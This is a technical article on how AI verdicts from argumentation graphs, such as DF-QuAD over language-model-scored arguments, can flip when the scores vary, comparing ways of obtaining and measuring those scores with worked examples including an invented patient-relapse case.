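# Stability of argumentation verdicts when language models score the arguments

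## How a model's scores become a verdict

Computational argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence that represents a disputed question as a graph. The nodes are arguments, and each link shows that one argument counts for or against another. A fixed rule then determines from the graph what a reasoner may accept. For most of the field's history, people supplied the arguments, or a program derived them from a store of rules and facts. In some recent systems, a large language model writes arguments for and against an option and gives each one a number for its strength. A formula then turns these numbers into a verdict to accept or reject the option.

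The formula is deterministic, so the same scores always give the same verdict. But an argument's score may change when someone repeats the request, rewords it or uses a different model, and the verdict may then change even though the case is the same. How often this happens depends partly on the model and partly on the steps between score and verdict.

### Graphs of attacks

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the field's basic object, the argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Dung deliberately left out the content and quality of the arguments. A semantics is a rule for picking sets of acceptable arguments from a framework, and each set it accepts is called an extension. An extension must be free of conflict, meaning that no member attacks another, and must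 defend itself, meaning that whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument back.

Grounded semantics is the cautious rule and gives exactly one extension. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, explain it as the position of someone who accepts only what is unavoidable and abstains as much as possible. The procedure for building the extension accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. Any arguments left over stay undecided. Preferred semantics is less cautious and returns every maximal set of arguments that is free of conflict and defends itself, and there may be several.

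If argument X attacks argument Y and nothing attacks X, grounded and preferred semantics both accept X and reject Y. They differ when X and Y attack each other, as in Dung's example about Richard Nixon: he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Grounded semantics starts from unattacked arguments. There are none here, so it accepts neither argument and leaves both undecided. Preferred semantics returns two extensions, one with only the Quaker argument and one with only the Republican argument.

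Anyone who needs a single answer must then decide how to read a list of extensions. Sceptical acceptance requires an argument to appear in every preferred extension, and credulous acceptance requires it to appear in at least one. The two Nixon arguments pass only the credulous test. Sceptical acceptance can accept arguments that grounded semantics leaves undecided. For example, if X and Y attack each other, both attack Z, and Z attacks W, then grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided. But each preferred extension contains either X or Y, and either one defeats Z, so W belongs to both extensions and is sceptically accepted.

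### Supports and base scores

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) extends a graph of attacks by letting arguments support one another and differ in strength. It consists of a finite set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. No argument may both attack and support the same target. The base score is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A gradual semantics then computes a final strength for each argument, also from 0 to 1, by adjusting its base score according to the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

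Most systems that use language models restrict these graphs to trees. One argument, the root, states the option or claim to decide, and every other argument has exactly one path to it. The calculation starts at the leaves and works inward to the root. A leaf's final strength equals its base score because nothing attacks or supports it.

Most of these systems use a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. DF-QuAD begins by pooling all the attackers of an argument into one number and all its supporters into another. For arguments with final strengths v₁ to vₙ the pooled strength is

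F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

and it is 0 when there are no such arguments. Two supporters at 0.50 and 0.40 pool to 1 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70. An extra supporter never lowers the pool, and a single one at 1 takes the pool to 1 whatever the others are worth. DF-QuAD then moves the argument's base score v₀ according to the gap between pooled support Vₛ and pooled attack Vₐ:

- if Vₛ is larger, final strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(Vₛ − Vₐ);
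- if Vₐ is larger, final strength = v₀ − v₀(Vₐ − Vₛ);
- if they are equal, final strength = v₀.

Net support raises the base score part of the way to 1, and net attack lowers it part of the way to 0. Suppose X has a score of 0.60, Y has a base score of 0.70, and no other argument bears on Y. If X attacks Y, then Y ends at 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.28. Grounded semantics would reject Y, whereas DF-QuAD lowers its score. If X supports Y, then Y ends at 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88.

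For a root with the neutral base score of 0.5, all three cases reduce to final strength = 0.5 + 0.5(Vₛ − Vₐ). The final strength exceeds 0.5 exactly when pooled support exceeds pooled attack, so a verdict based on that threshold depends only on which is larger, however small the difference. Other gradual semantics, including quadratic energy and Euler-based semantics, combine the same inputs using different formulas.

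### The argumentative language model

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to arguments that a language model writes and scores. The system decides whether a claim, such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", is true. It prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, and allows the model to decline if it finds no convincing argument. At depth 1, the claim and these two arguments form a graph of three nodes. At depth 2, the system also requests a supporter and an attacker for each of the two arguments, which makes seven nodes in all. Another prompt presents each argument with its parent and requests a confidence between 0% and 100%, which becomes the argument's base score. DF-QuAD computes the final strengths, and the system labels the claim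 true if the claim's final strength is above 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because it suited the task, and they did not tune it. Their rule accepts only scores above 0.5. Many builders will prefer to accept at 0.5 or more, and the verdicts below use that rule. The two rules disagree only when the root's score is exactly 0.5, which can easily happen when a model answers in round numbers and gives both sides the same score.

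The root needs its own base score, and Freedman and colleagues tried two ways of setting it. A neutral root starts at 0.5, so only the arguments determine its final score, while an estimated root starts at the model's own confidence in the claim. In the Kepler example, the supporter scores 0.85 and the attacker 0.70, and DF-QuAD gives a neutral root a final score of 0.575. The paper's illustration shows 0.75, which the formula yields only if the root starts at about 0.71.

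The choice between a neutral and an estimated root affects accuracy. Freedman and colleagues tested the system on 500 claims from each of three sets, adapted from questions about common misconceptions, questions that need strategic reasoning, and medical board exams. At depth 1, the estimated root was more accurate in 21 of 22 comparisons. With GPT-4o on the medical claims, accuracy was 0.74 from a neutral root and 0.83 from an estimated one, compared with 0.85 when the researchers asked the model directly whether the claim was true. The most likely explanation is that an estimated root brings the model's direct opinion back in, and that this opinion was better than the arguments the model could produce for it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well write and score better arguments. A neutral root loses some accuracy, but it lets a reader trace the verdict entirely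 to stated arguments.

Several later systems keep the neutral root. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) keeps both the neutral root and DF-QuAD, but trains the argument writer and the scorer, and allows any number of attackers and supporters at depth 1. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) derives the arguments' base scores from a person's preferences among them. It fixes every option's base score at 0.5 and picks the option with the highest final strength. Its running example is a feeding robot that can move slowly or fast. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) also puts a decision option at the root rather than a factual claim. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) is an interactive version that lets users add arguments to the graph and choose among semantics.

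Freedman and colleagues wanted people to be able to dispute a verdict, and they proved a property that makes this possible. An argument is "con" if the path from it to the root contains an odd number of attacks, and "pro" if the number is even. Under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the root's final score, and raising the base score of a con argument never increases it. In one of their examples, a person notices a fallacy in an attacking argument and cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which moves the claim from false to true. The design is meant to respond to such corrections, but an accidental change in the score would have the same effect, which is why unstable scores are a problem.

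### The relapse case

In an invented case, a patient has relapsed, and an AI assistant knows this but the family does not. The root is "the assistant should tell the family about the patient's relapse", with a neutral base score of 0.5. The model scores the supporter S, "telling them could prevent serious harm", at 0.70 and the attacker A, "the patient asked for confidentiality", at 0.60. DF-QuAD gives 0.5 + 0.5(0.70 − 0.60) = 0.55, so the verdict is "accept", meaning that the assistant should tell the family.

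Now the model produces one more argument, C, "the family could not prevent the harm", which attacks S. The model scores C at 0.20. S falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.56, just below A. The root becomes 0.5 − 0.5(0.60 − 0.56) = 0.48, and the verdict is reject.

| Argument | Role | Base score | Final strength without C | Final strength with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root: tell the family | option to decide | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
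| S: could prevent serious harm | supports the root | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| A: patient asked for confidentiality | attacks the root | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: family could not prevent the harm | attacks S | 0.20 | absent | 0.20 |

C is a weak argument, but it is relevant and the sides were close, so it is not a defect in itself that C can overturn the verdict. The worry is a flip, which is a change of verdict when someone draws the scores again for the same case and the same arguments. If the model had given C a score of 0.14 instead of 0.20, S would have ended at 0.602 and the root at 0.501, and the assistant would have told the family. The verdict changes when C's score crosses one seventh, or about 0.143.

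Using the model's own estimate for the root would have hidden this sensitivity without removing the judgement behind it. If the model had scored the root at 0.70, the same three arguments would have lowered it only to 0.67, and the verdict would have been a clear accept. That verdict would have depended almost entirely on the stability of one number, the model's unexplained opinion of the whole question. Unlike in the Kepler example, there is also no label to check the verdict against, so its stability and the quality of its reasons matter more.

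### Letting values decide which attacks succeed

DF-QuAD settles the relapse case by subtracting one score from another, while a different tradition settles such cases by asking which moral value matters more. Bench-Capon observes in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that in moral and legal disputes, an argument can attack another without defeating it. Someone who wants higher income tax for the sake of equality may agree that enterprise deserves reward and still support the tax, because they value equality more. Bench-Capon therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes and adds a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the target's value ranks above the attacker's. The framework then applies preferred semantics using only the successful attacks.

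In this form, the relapse case has S and A attacking each other, since S recommends telling the family and A recommends silence. Without a ranking, there are two preferred extensions and no decision, as with the two Nixon arguments. If preventing harm ranks above confidentiality, A's attack fails, S defeats A, and the assistant should tell the family. Under the opposite ranking, it should stay silent.

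C has a larger effect here than it had in the DF-QuAD calculation. Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as tied to no value and able to defeat any other argument. C is factual and nothing attacks it, so it defeats S completely, and A survives under either ranking. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if it survives under every ranking of the values and "subjectively acceptable" if it needs a particular ranking. This is difficult to apply in a system built on a language model because C counts in full or not at all, so someone has to decide whether an argument with a score of 0.20 belongs in the graph.

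An argument can also be objectively acceptable without relying on a fact that overrides the values. In Bench-Capon's main example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin by accident, enters the house of Carla, also a diabetic, and uses some of hers. Six arguments about life and property attack one another, and the argument that Hal must compensate Carla survives whichever value ranks higher. If Carla is instead a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, the argument that Hal endangered her life no longer applies, and whether he must compensate her depends on the ranking. A verdict that holds under either ranking is attractive to anyone who doubts where the ranking comes from, because it doesn't require a reliable ranking of these two values.

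Bench-Capon takes the ranking of values from the audience for the arguments. An automated system may have no audience to consult, but it can use the model's scores instead. With S at 0.70 and A at 0.60, the system can infer that harm prevention outranks confidentiality in this case and let A's attack fail. The scores then serve as moral weights. DF-QuAD implicitly treats them the same way when it uses A's 0.60 for confidentiality to reduce S's 0.70 for harm prevention.

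Models often appear to lack a stable ranking to report. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The choices can form a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that if cruelty is worse than disloyalty and disloyalty is worse than desecration, cruelty must be worse than desecration. They read the probability of each choice from the first token, roughly the first word, of the model's answer. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the model gave at least 50% probability to the choice consistent with a single ranking in every pair. Only 8 sets met a 90% threshold. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or whether the choices were transitive, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

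The models in that experiment answered without reasoning first, and they might choose differently if they could reason. They also made forced choices rather than giving scores from 0 to 1. Scores would hide judgements that don't form a consistent order, because numbers can always be ranked. Averaging can hide them too. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices over all levels of severity and both orders of presentation, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the separate sets of choices that went into it.

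### Three things a score may mean

A "strength" score may represent the probability that an argument is true, its persuasiveness (how far it would move an audience), or its moral importance (the weight it deserves if it is true). These quantities differ in the relapse case. If the patient's request for confidentiality is in the notes, the probability that A is true is close to 1, so its score of 0.60 makes sense only as a judgement of how much the request should count or how far it would sway someone. C is a guess about what the family could do, and its 0.20 reads most naturally as a probability. S involves both the chance of preventing harm and the gravity of that harm.

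The meaning chosen for the scores can change the verdict even without noise. Suppose the builder asks only for the probability that each argument is true, and the model still scores S at 0.70 but raises A to 1.00. Without C, the root's final score is now 0.5 + 0.5(0.70 − 1.00) = 0.35, so the verdict changes from accept to a clear reject. Under this scoring, a certain but trivial fact would count as much as a certain and serious one.

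In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken makes the general case for saying which quantity one means. Following Aristotle, Prakken separates logical strength (how well the available premises and arguments support a conclusion), dialectical strength (how well an argument holds up in a critical discussion) and rhetorical strength (how well it persuades). A change can increase one kind of strength and reduce another. For example, adding an intermediate step gives critics one more place to attack an argument, but may make it more persuasive if the audience already believes each step. Prakken doubts that the three should be merged, and holds that anyone who merges them should first define each separately. Ethical applications also need to separate out moral importance, which Prakken does not list.

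Prakken raises the related question of whether the graph's nodes are single statements or whole inferences from premises to conclusion. In the relapse case they are statements, and the links are reasons for or against them, so it makes sense to weigh support against attack, as DF-QuAD does. If the nodes were whole inferences, a "supporter" might be part of the argument it supports, and counting it as extra support would make little sense.

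Existing systems tend to combine several criteria in one score. Freedman and colleagues prompted the model for its confidence that an argument makes a compelling case for or against its parent. The model was to consider both how well the argument supports or refutes the parent and whether the argument is correct, accurate and truthful, then report a likelihood that the argument is valid. For a factual claim this probably does limited harm, since relevance and truth both bear on whether the claim is true. But when the root contains the word "should", there is no single fact for the likelihood to be about. *ARGORA* (2026) explicitly computes its base score as the mean of task relevance, evidence support and logical soundness, so an argument with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 on those criteria gets 0.7, the same as one with 0.7 on all three. Neither system scores moral importance separately.

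*A unified setting for inference and decision* (2012) gives an argument about a decision two separate values, the certainty of the beliefs it uses and the importance of the goals that the decision would satisfy or violate. A DF-QuAD graph holds only one number per argument, so a builder who wants both values needs a rule for combining them, and multiplication is an obvious choice. S could then score 0.70 for a 0.78 chance of preventing a harm of weight 0.90, or for a 0.90 chance of preventing a harm of weight 0.78. News about the family's situation should change only the chance. But if the system stores only the product and the next score is 0.60, nobody can tell whether the model's estimate of the chance or its weight for the harm has changed.

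## Choosing how to obtain the scores

A builder can obtain base scores by asking a model for a number, inferring one from how well several sampled texts agree, training a scorer, giving every argument the same score, or setting the scores once and reusing them for many cases. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* derives them from a person's preferences. These methods are subject to different kinds of noise. Averaging repeated scores reduces independent noise, which affects each score separately, but it does not remove a shared shift, which moves all the scores together, for example after a change of prompt or model.

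### Asking the model for a number

Most systems prompt a model for a number and use it as the base score. The model usually samples its answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may produce a different score each time. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' outputs, averages eight sampled scores to estimate the expected score. If the samples are independent, the standard deviation of the average is about 2.8 times smaller than that of a single score.

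If the provider reveals the probability of each possible answer, a builder can calculate the mean score directly. Suppose the model gives a 55% probability to a score of 0.7 and 45% to 0.5. The most likely score is 0.7 and the mean is 0.61. If a small change reverses the two probabilities, the most likely score drops to 0.5, but the mean drops only to 0.59. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for the mean because taking only the most likely score discards the rest of the distribution. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that using the distribution usually beat taking a single score, although the best range of scores to offer the model varied between models and datasets. If the model reasons before it answers, the mean covers only the uncertainty that remains after one chain of reasoning, so the builder still has to repeat the whole request.

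Averaging does not remove the effect of the question's wording, which can change every score at once. The evidence on wording is mixed, and it concerns confidence in factual answers, not the strength of arguments. *Look It Up* (2025) put two similar confidence questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly robust to rewording, but less so in smaller models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.126 between two answer formats, one of which asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. That experiment included models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference. Even a high correlation does not rule out a shift shared by all the scores, since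 the correlation would be 1 if new wording raised every score by exactly 0.1.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence sometimes clusters near 9 or 10, which makes it unsuitable for fine distinctions. It also reports that the tone of a prompt can raise the scores without making them more informative. Very high scores are especially harmful when DF-QuAD combines them with others. *ARGORA* excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1 because extreme values can dominate the rest of the graph.

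In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o mini pick one of seven labels, from "certain" to "uncertain", instead of giving a number. A fixed table then converts the label into a score. A small change in the model's judgement will often leave the label the same, but when the label changes, the score jumps. If the seven labels were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, each step would be about 0.17, more than the 0.10 between S and A in the relapse case. Other models write the arguments, and Ng and colleagues use a separate scorer to reduce systematic bias. By contrast, in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the agent that writes an argument also scores it.

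Ng and colleagues ran each version of their system three times and found a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.019. They take this as evidence of reproducibility, but runs with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts on individual claims. Two runs that each judge 70% of claims correctly could disagree on as many as 60% of all claims if they make their errors on different ones.

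### Inferring confidence from sampled texts

A program can also have the model respond to the same request several times and measure how much the responses agree. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares three such methods with direct prompting, using the argumentative language model of Freedman and colleagues. Each method samples ten responses and uses a separate classifier to detect whether one implies or contradicts another.

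- **Semantic entropy** groups texts that imply each other, adds up the probabilities within each group to get p, and computes −Σ p log p over the groups. The result is 0 if all the texts make the same point, and about 0.69 if the probability is split evenly between two points.
- **Eccentricity** builds a graph from the implication scores between pairs of texts, uses it to place each text as a point in space, and measures how far the points lie from their centre.
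- **LUQ**, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, converts the classifier's outputs for each pair into a similarity between 0 and 1 and averages the similarities.

The raw results can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues converted them by quantile binning, sorting the values into 20 groups of roughly equal size and mapping the groups linearly onto that range. This prevents a few extreme values from crowding the rest into a narrow part of the range, but each score then reflects only an argument's approximate rank in its batch. About half of the arguments will score above 0.5 however good or bad they all are, and an argument's score can change because the others in the batch have changed. A system that handles one case at a time has no batch, so it would need a stored set of values for comparison. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the binning probably made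 these methods less accurate.

Agreement between texts is also a doubtful measure of an argument's strength. If a model gives a different good reason each time it is asked for support, the texts disagree and the confidence score is low, even though the case for the option is strong. A trivial argument that the model writes every time would score highly. These methods also need texts that the model generated, so they cannot score an argument that a user adds.

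### How direct prompting compared

Zhou and colleagues used the same three sets of 500 claims as Freedman and colleagues, and three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. Combining these with trees of depth 1 or 2 and a neutral or estimated root gave 36 configurations. They ran semantic entropy in only 24 of them because it needs probabilities that were unavailable for GPT-4o mini.

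Direct prompting was the most accurate method in 25 configurations, and in the other 11 it was not significantly worse than the best. LUQ was best in 10, including one tie with direct prompting, and semantic entropy and eccentricity were best in one each. Direct prompting led the next best method by as much as 0.146 and never trailed the best by more than 0.028. LUQ's one consistent success was with Llama on StrategyClaim, where it was the most accurate in all four configurations. Claims in that set take several steps of reasoning to check. Direct prompting also had the best Brier score (the mean squared difference between a claim's final strength and its correct label of 1 or 0) in 18 configurations, compared with 9 for LUQ, 7 for semantic entropy and 2 for eccentricity.

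Configurations with a neutral root compare the scoring methods more clearly, because an estimated root always got its score from direct prompting, whichever method scored the arguments. That could make a poor method look more accurate. With GPT-4o mini on the claims about misconceptions at depth 1, eccentricity was right 51% of the time with a neutral root and 72% with an estimated one. Direct prompting was best or tied for best in 16 of the 18 configurations with a neutral root.

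However, the study measures accuracy but not stability, because Zhou and colleagues ran every configuration only once. Their confidence intervals, which come from resampling the 500 claims, indicate how the results might differ on other claims, but not how many verdicts would flip if the model scored the same arguments again. The verdicts of the most accurate method could also flip most often.

### Training a scorer

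Inference-time argumentation, the method in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, uses a trained scorer instead of prompting a language model for a number. A language model is given the claim, the argument, and whether the argument supports or attacks the claim. A small neural network called a regression head then converts the model's internal representation of this text into a number from 0 to 1. Because the scorer does this without generating text, there is no sampling, and scoring the same text twice should give the same number, apart from small numerical differences. Rewording the argument or retraining the scorer can still change the score.

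Training begins by fitting the regression head to the scores that the untrained model gives when prompted. The scorer then trains on claims with known labels, which are 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain. It scores the arguments for and against a claim, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. The loss is the squared difference between that strength and the label. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the training algorithm can work backwards through the formula to find how much each base score contributed to the error.

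For example, suppose a true claim has a neutral root, a supporter at 0.70 and an attacker at 0.60. Its final strength is 0.55, so the loss is 0.45², or about 0.20. Training reduces the loss by raising the supporter's score and lowering the attacker's. Nobody has to label the individual arguments, but training also raises the score of a bad argument for a true claim.

Two optional losses act on the arguments directly. The consistency loss penalises the scorer for giving different scores to paraphrases of one argument. For n paraphrases with scores t₁ to tₙ and mean t̄, it is

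(1/n) Σ (tᵢ − t̄)².

Three paraphrases scored 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 have a loss of about 0.0067, and three with equal scores have a loss of 0. The ranking loss uses arguments listed from strongest to weakest. For each pair, it adds a penalty unless the stronger argument scores at least 0.1 higher than the weaker one. GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases and the ranked arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the rankings.

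The verdict is false if the final strength is at most one third, true if it is at least two thirds, and uncertain in between. With a neutral root, a verdict of true requires pooled support to exceed pooled attack by at least one third. The relapse case would be uncertain with or without C, but a case with a final strength near one third or two thirds could still change verdict.

The main experiments used the model Qwen3-8B and two test sets. One has 750 claims divided almost evenly among the three labels, and the other has 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. Results for AVeriTeC are balanced accuracies, which give each label equal weight. In the accuracy tests, all the rows below use the same arguments, so only the scores differ. Paraphrase variance is the average variance among scores for paraphrases of one argument. Rank agreement is 1 when the scores match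 the expected order of quality.

| How the arguments got their scores | Accuracy, 750 claims | Balanced accuracy, AVeriTeC | Paraphrase variance | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed at 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 | – | – |
| Direct prompting | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.013 | 0.878 |
| Trained on Qwen's arguments, claim labels only | 0.588 | 0.415 | 0.007 | 0.525 |
| The same, with consistency and ranking losses | 0.590 | 0.471 | 0.005 | 0.944 |
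| Trained on GPT-5's arguments, claim labels only | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.008 | 0.709 |
| The same, with consistency and ranking losses | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.006 | 0.921 |

The best scorer on the 750 claims also beat a version of Qwen fine-tuned to output labels without arguments, which reached 0.659. On AVeriTeC, the best model without arguments was still slightly ahead at 0.485. The gains over the best untrained argumentative system were smaller with a second model, Gemma 4, at 2.5 percentage points on the 750 claims and 3.7 on AVeriTeC.

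At best, training reduced paraphrase variance from 0.013 to 0.005. The standard deviation fell from about 0.11 to 0.07, which is useful but still large compared with the gap of 0.10 between S and A. No experiment tests the consistency loss separately, because it is always used with the ranking loss. Most of the improvement came without either loss, since training on claim labels alone reduced the variance to 0.007 or 0.008. Together, the two losses improved rank agreement considerably, but their effect on accuracy was erratic. For the scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments, they reduced accuracy on the 750 claims from 0.677 to 0.584. The experiments do not measure how many verdicts change when the arguments are paraphrased, which a builder would most want to know.

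### Giving every argument the same score

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) retrieves documents relevant to a claim and gives the claim and every passage the same base score of 0.5. The language model only labels relations. It decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and then which of the relevant passages support or contradict each other. The system then computes the final strengths using quadratic energy semantics.

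Because the scores are fixed, the noise comes from the labels instead. If the model changes a passage's label from support to contradiction, the passage's full weight moves to the other side. When Zhu and colleagues tested the system with three rewordings of its prompts, accuracy varied less if the graph contained only links between passages and the claim, probably because the model had fewer relations to label, but it was also lower than with the full graph. By contrast, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes graphs in which each attack or support has its own weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. A tree of seven arguments would then need six extra numbers, any of which could vary.

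Uniform scores were more accurate than the document retriever's relevance scores in Zhu and colleagues' tests. This is a weak comparison, because a relevant document may still be a poor reason to believe a claim. The table's results for Qwen are more informative. Direct prompting beat uniform scores by three percentage points on one test set and by almost nothing on the other, so an untrained small model's scores may add little to what the graph already contains.

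The main drawback of uniform scores is that the number of arguments can decide the verdict. Under DF-QuAD, n supporters scored at 0.5 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so if the root is neutral and the arguments aren't linked to each other, the side with more arguments wins. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) found in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* that their adaptation of ArgRAG reduced to majority voting. They tested it on questions about simulated people's habits, using five conflicting sources such as plans, self-reports and device logs. Majority voting was right about 69% of the time, compared with 77.3% for using the single best source for each question, because several biased sources could outvote an accurate one. A model that writes the same reason twice in different words could distort a verdict in the same way.

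In the relapse case, S and A would tie at 0.5 and leave the root at 0.5, which is just enough to accept. Adding C at 0.5 would reduce S to 0.25 and the root to 0.375. The verdict would then depend on whether the model generates C, even if C is a weak argument.

### Setting the scores once

In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni build a general argument tree for each option before considering any case. They apply their system, ArgEval, to treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads four clinical guidelines, lists the treatments, and writes and scores arguments for and against each one. It also gives each argument a condition, such as the patient being at least 65. For each patient, the model extracts facts from the case description, and a program deletes every argument whose condition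 the patient does not meet, along with any arguments below it. DF-QuAD then computes the final strengths. Running the same case again can change the verdict only if the model extracts different facts.

But the scores still come from a model, and an error in building the tree can affect every later case. Dejl, Williams and Toni tested ArgEval on 360 patient descriptions with nine treatments each, using labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The share of recommendations that matched the labels ranged from 0.44 to 0.85 across eight versions built with one model, and from 0.63 to 0.88 with another. For systems that wrote and scored new arguments for each patient, the share ranged only from 0.82 to 0.87. The ArgEval versions differed in depth, in whether the model scored the root, and in whether it received a template for its arguments. With only one reported result per version, the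 effect of these settings can't be separated from chance in the building process.

Corrections to a shared tree also carry over to later cases. ArgEval had wrongly recommended a radiotherapy dose of 60 Gy for an 85-year-old patient. The researchers lowered the scores of four supporting arguments, which had ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, to 0.75. They raised the scores of two attacking arguments, one from 0.85 to 0.97 and the other from 0.80 to 0.90, and clarified the definitions of two patient facts. Together, these changes raised the match rate for all patients from 0.80 to 0.88.

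But the corrected verdict on the 60 Gy dose has a very small margin. The four supporters pool to 0.9961 and the two attackers to 0.9970, which puts the root at 0.4995. If one supporter scored 0.81 instead of 0.75, the root would be above 0.5 again. Rerunning the case would not reveal this sensitivity, because the scores stay fixed. A builder therefore needs to test how a shared tree's verdicts respond to score changes, even if they never vary in use.

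Reusing arguments across patients makes careful scoring more practical. The ArgEval versions generated at most 2.3 million output tokens in the whole experiment, compared with about 20 million or more for the systems that built new arguments for each patient. A builder could use some of the tokens saved to score each shared argument many times and store the mean.

### Scoring moral arguments

The accuracy comparisons above all rely on correct labels, and the relapse case has none. Zhou and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence for using direct prompting on moral arguments. A better reason to use it is that the user can ask for the intended quantity, such as how much a request for confidentiality should count if the patient made one and, separately, how likely it is that the patient did. The methods based on sampled texts measure whether a model keeps making the same point, which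 has little to do with moral importance.

Moral scores may need more repeats than factual ones. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) argues that scores can vary far more on subjective questions than on factual ones, and proposes concentrating a limited number of repeats where the variance is highest. In the relapse case, this would probably mean scoring the importance of confidentiality more times than whether the patient asked for it.

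Training is harder to justify. The main loss in inference-time argumentation needs labelled claims, and the researchers removed prescriptive claims such as "We should ban lotteries" from their test data. The consistency loss needs only paraphrases, so a builder could apply it to moral arguments. This loss cannot work alone, because a scorer that gives every argument 0.5 satisfies it perfectly. The ranking loss could separate the scores of strong and weak arguments, but someone would have to decide which moral arguments are stronger. If people disagree, the builder could follow *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which trains a model to match the distribution of human ratings instead of a single answer. The scores would still depend on who the raters were, and consistent scoring would not make the raters' judgements correct.

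Giving every argument the same score avoids asking a model for moral weights, but it is not morally neutral, because it counts a minor inconvenience as much as a death. It is reasonable only if someone has already limited the graph to considerations of similar importance.

A reusable framework seems the most promising choice for moral arguments that recur, because people can review the weights before any case arises. A hospital ethics committee could decide how much a patient's request for confidentiality should count and apply that weight to every such request. ArgEval's conditions can include or exclude an argument but cannot adjust its weight, so the committee would need separate arguments for a casual request and an emphatic one. A model could propose the initial scores over several draws and wordings, and the committee could look most closely at the arguments whose scores varied most.

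## Measuring how much the scores vary

A builder must measure how much the scores vary, and how much of the variation comes from sampling, the prompt and the model, before averaging out the noise or having a committee review the least stable scores. Repeating one prompt shows only the variation from sampling.

### Crossing runs, prompts and models

The argument texts have to stay the same throughout. If the model writes new arguments each time, a higher score may reflect a better argument. The builder then has every model score every argument under every prompt, which statisticians call a crossed design, and repeats each combination several times. With the three arguments of the relapse case, four prompts, two models and five runs, this takes 120 scores. The prompts should be different wordings of the same question. Replacing "how much should this reason count?" with "how likely is this to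 be true?" would change what the score means.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used a crossed design to put moral dilemmas to 22 models. Each model answered each version of a dilemma ten times in every combination of three question formats and two orders of the possible actions, which makes 60 answers. Sauter and Schirmer averaged these into one probability that the model would break the moral rule at stake. The average suited their aim of seeing how judgements change when, for example, the victim becomes a relative, but it doesn't show how much of the variation came from the format, the order or the repeats.

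A variance split does show this. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + model–prompt effect + run effect.

The model effect is how far one model's scores lie above or below the overall average, and the prompt effect is the same measure for one prompt wording. The model–prompt effect is the extent to which a wording shifts one model's scores more than another's. The run effect is the remaining variation between answers to an identical request. If every model–prompt combination has the same number of runs, the variances of these effects add up to the total variance, so each accounts for a share of it. Independent sampling noise counts toward the run effect, while a shift shared by all scores from one model or prompt counts toward the model or prompt effect.

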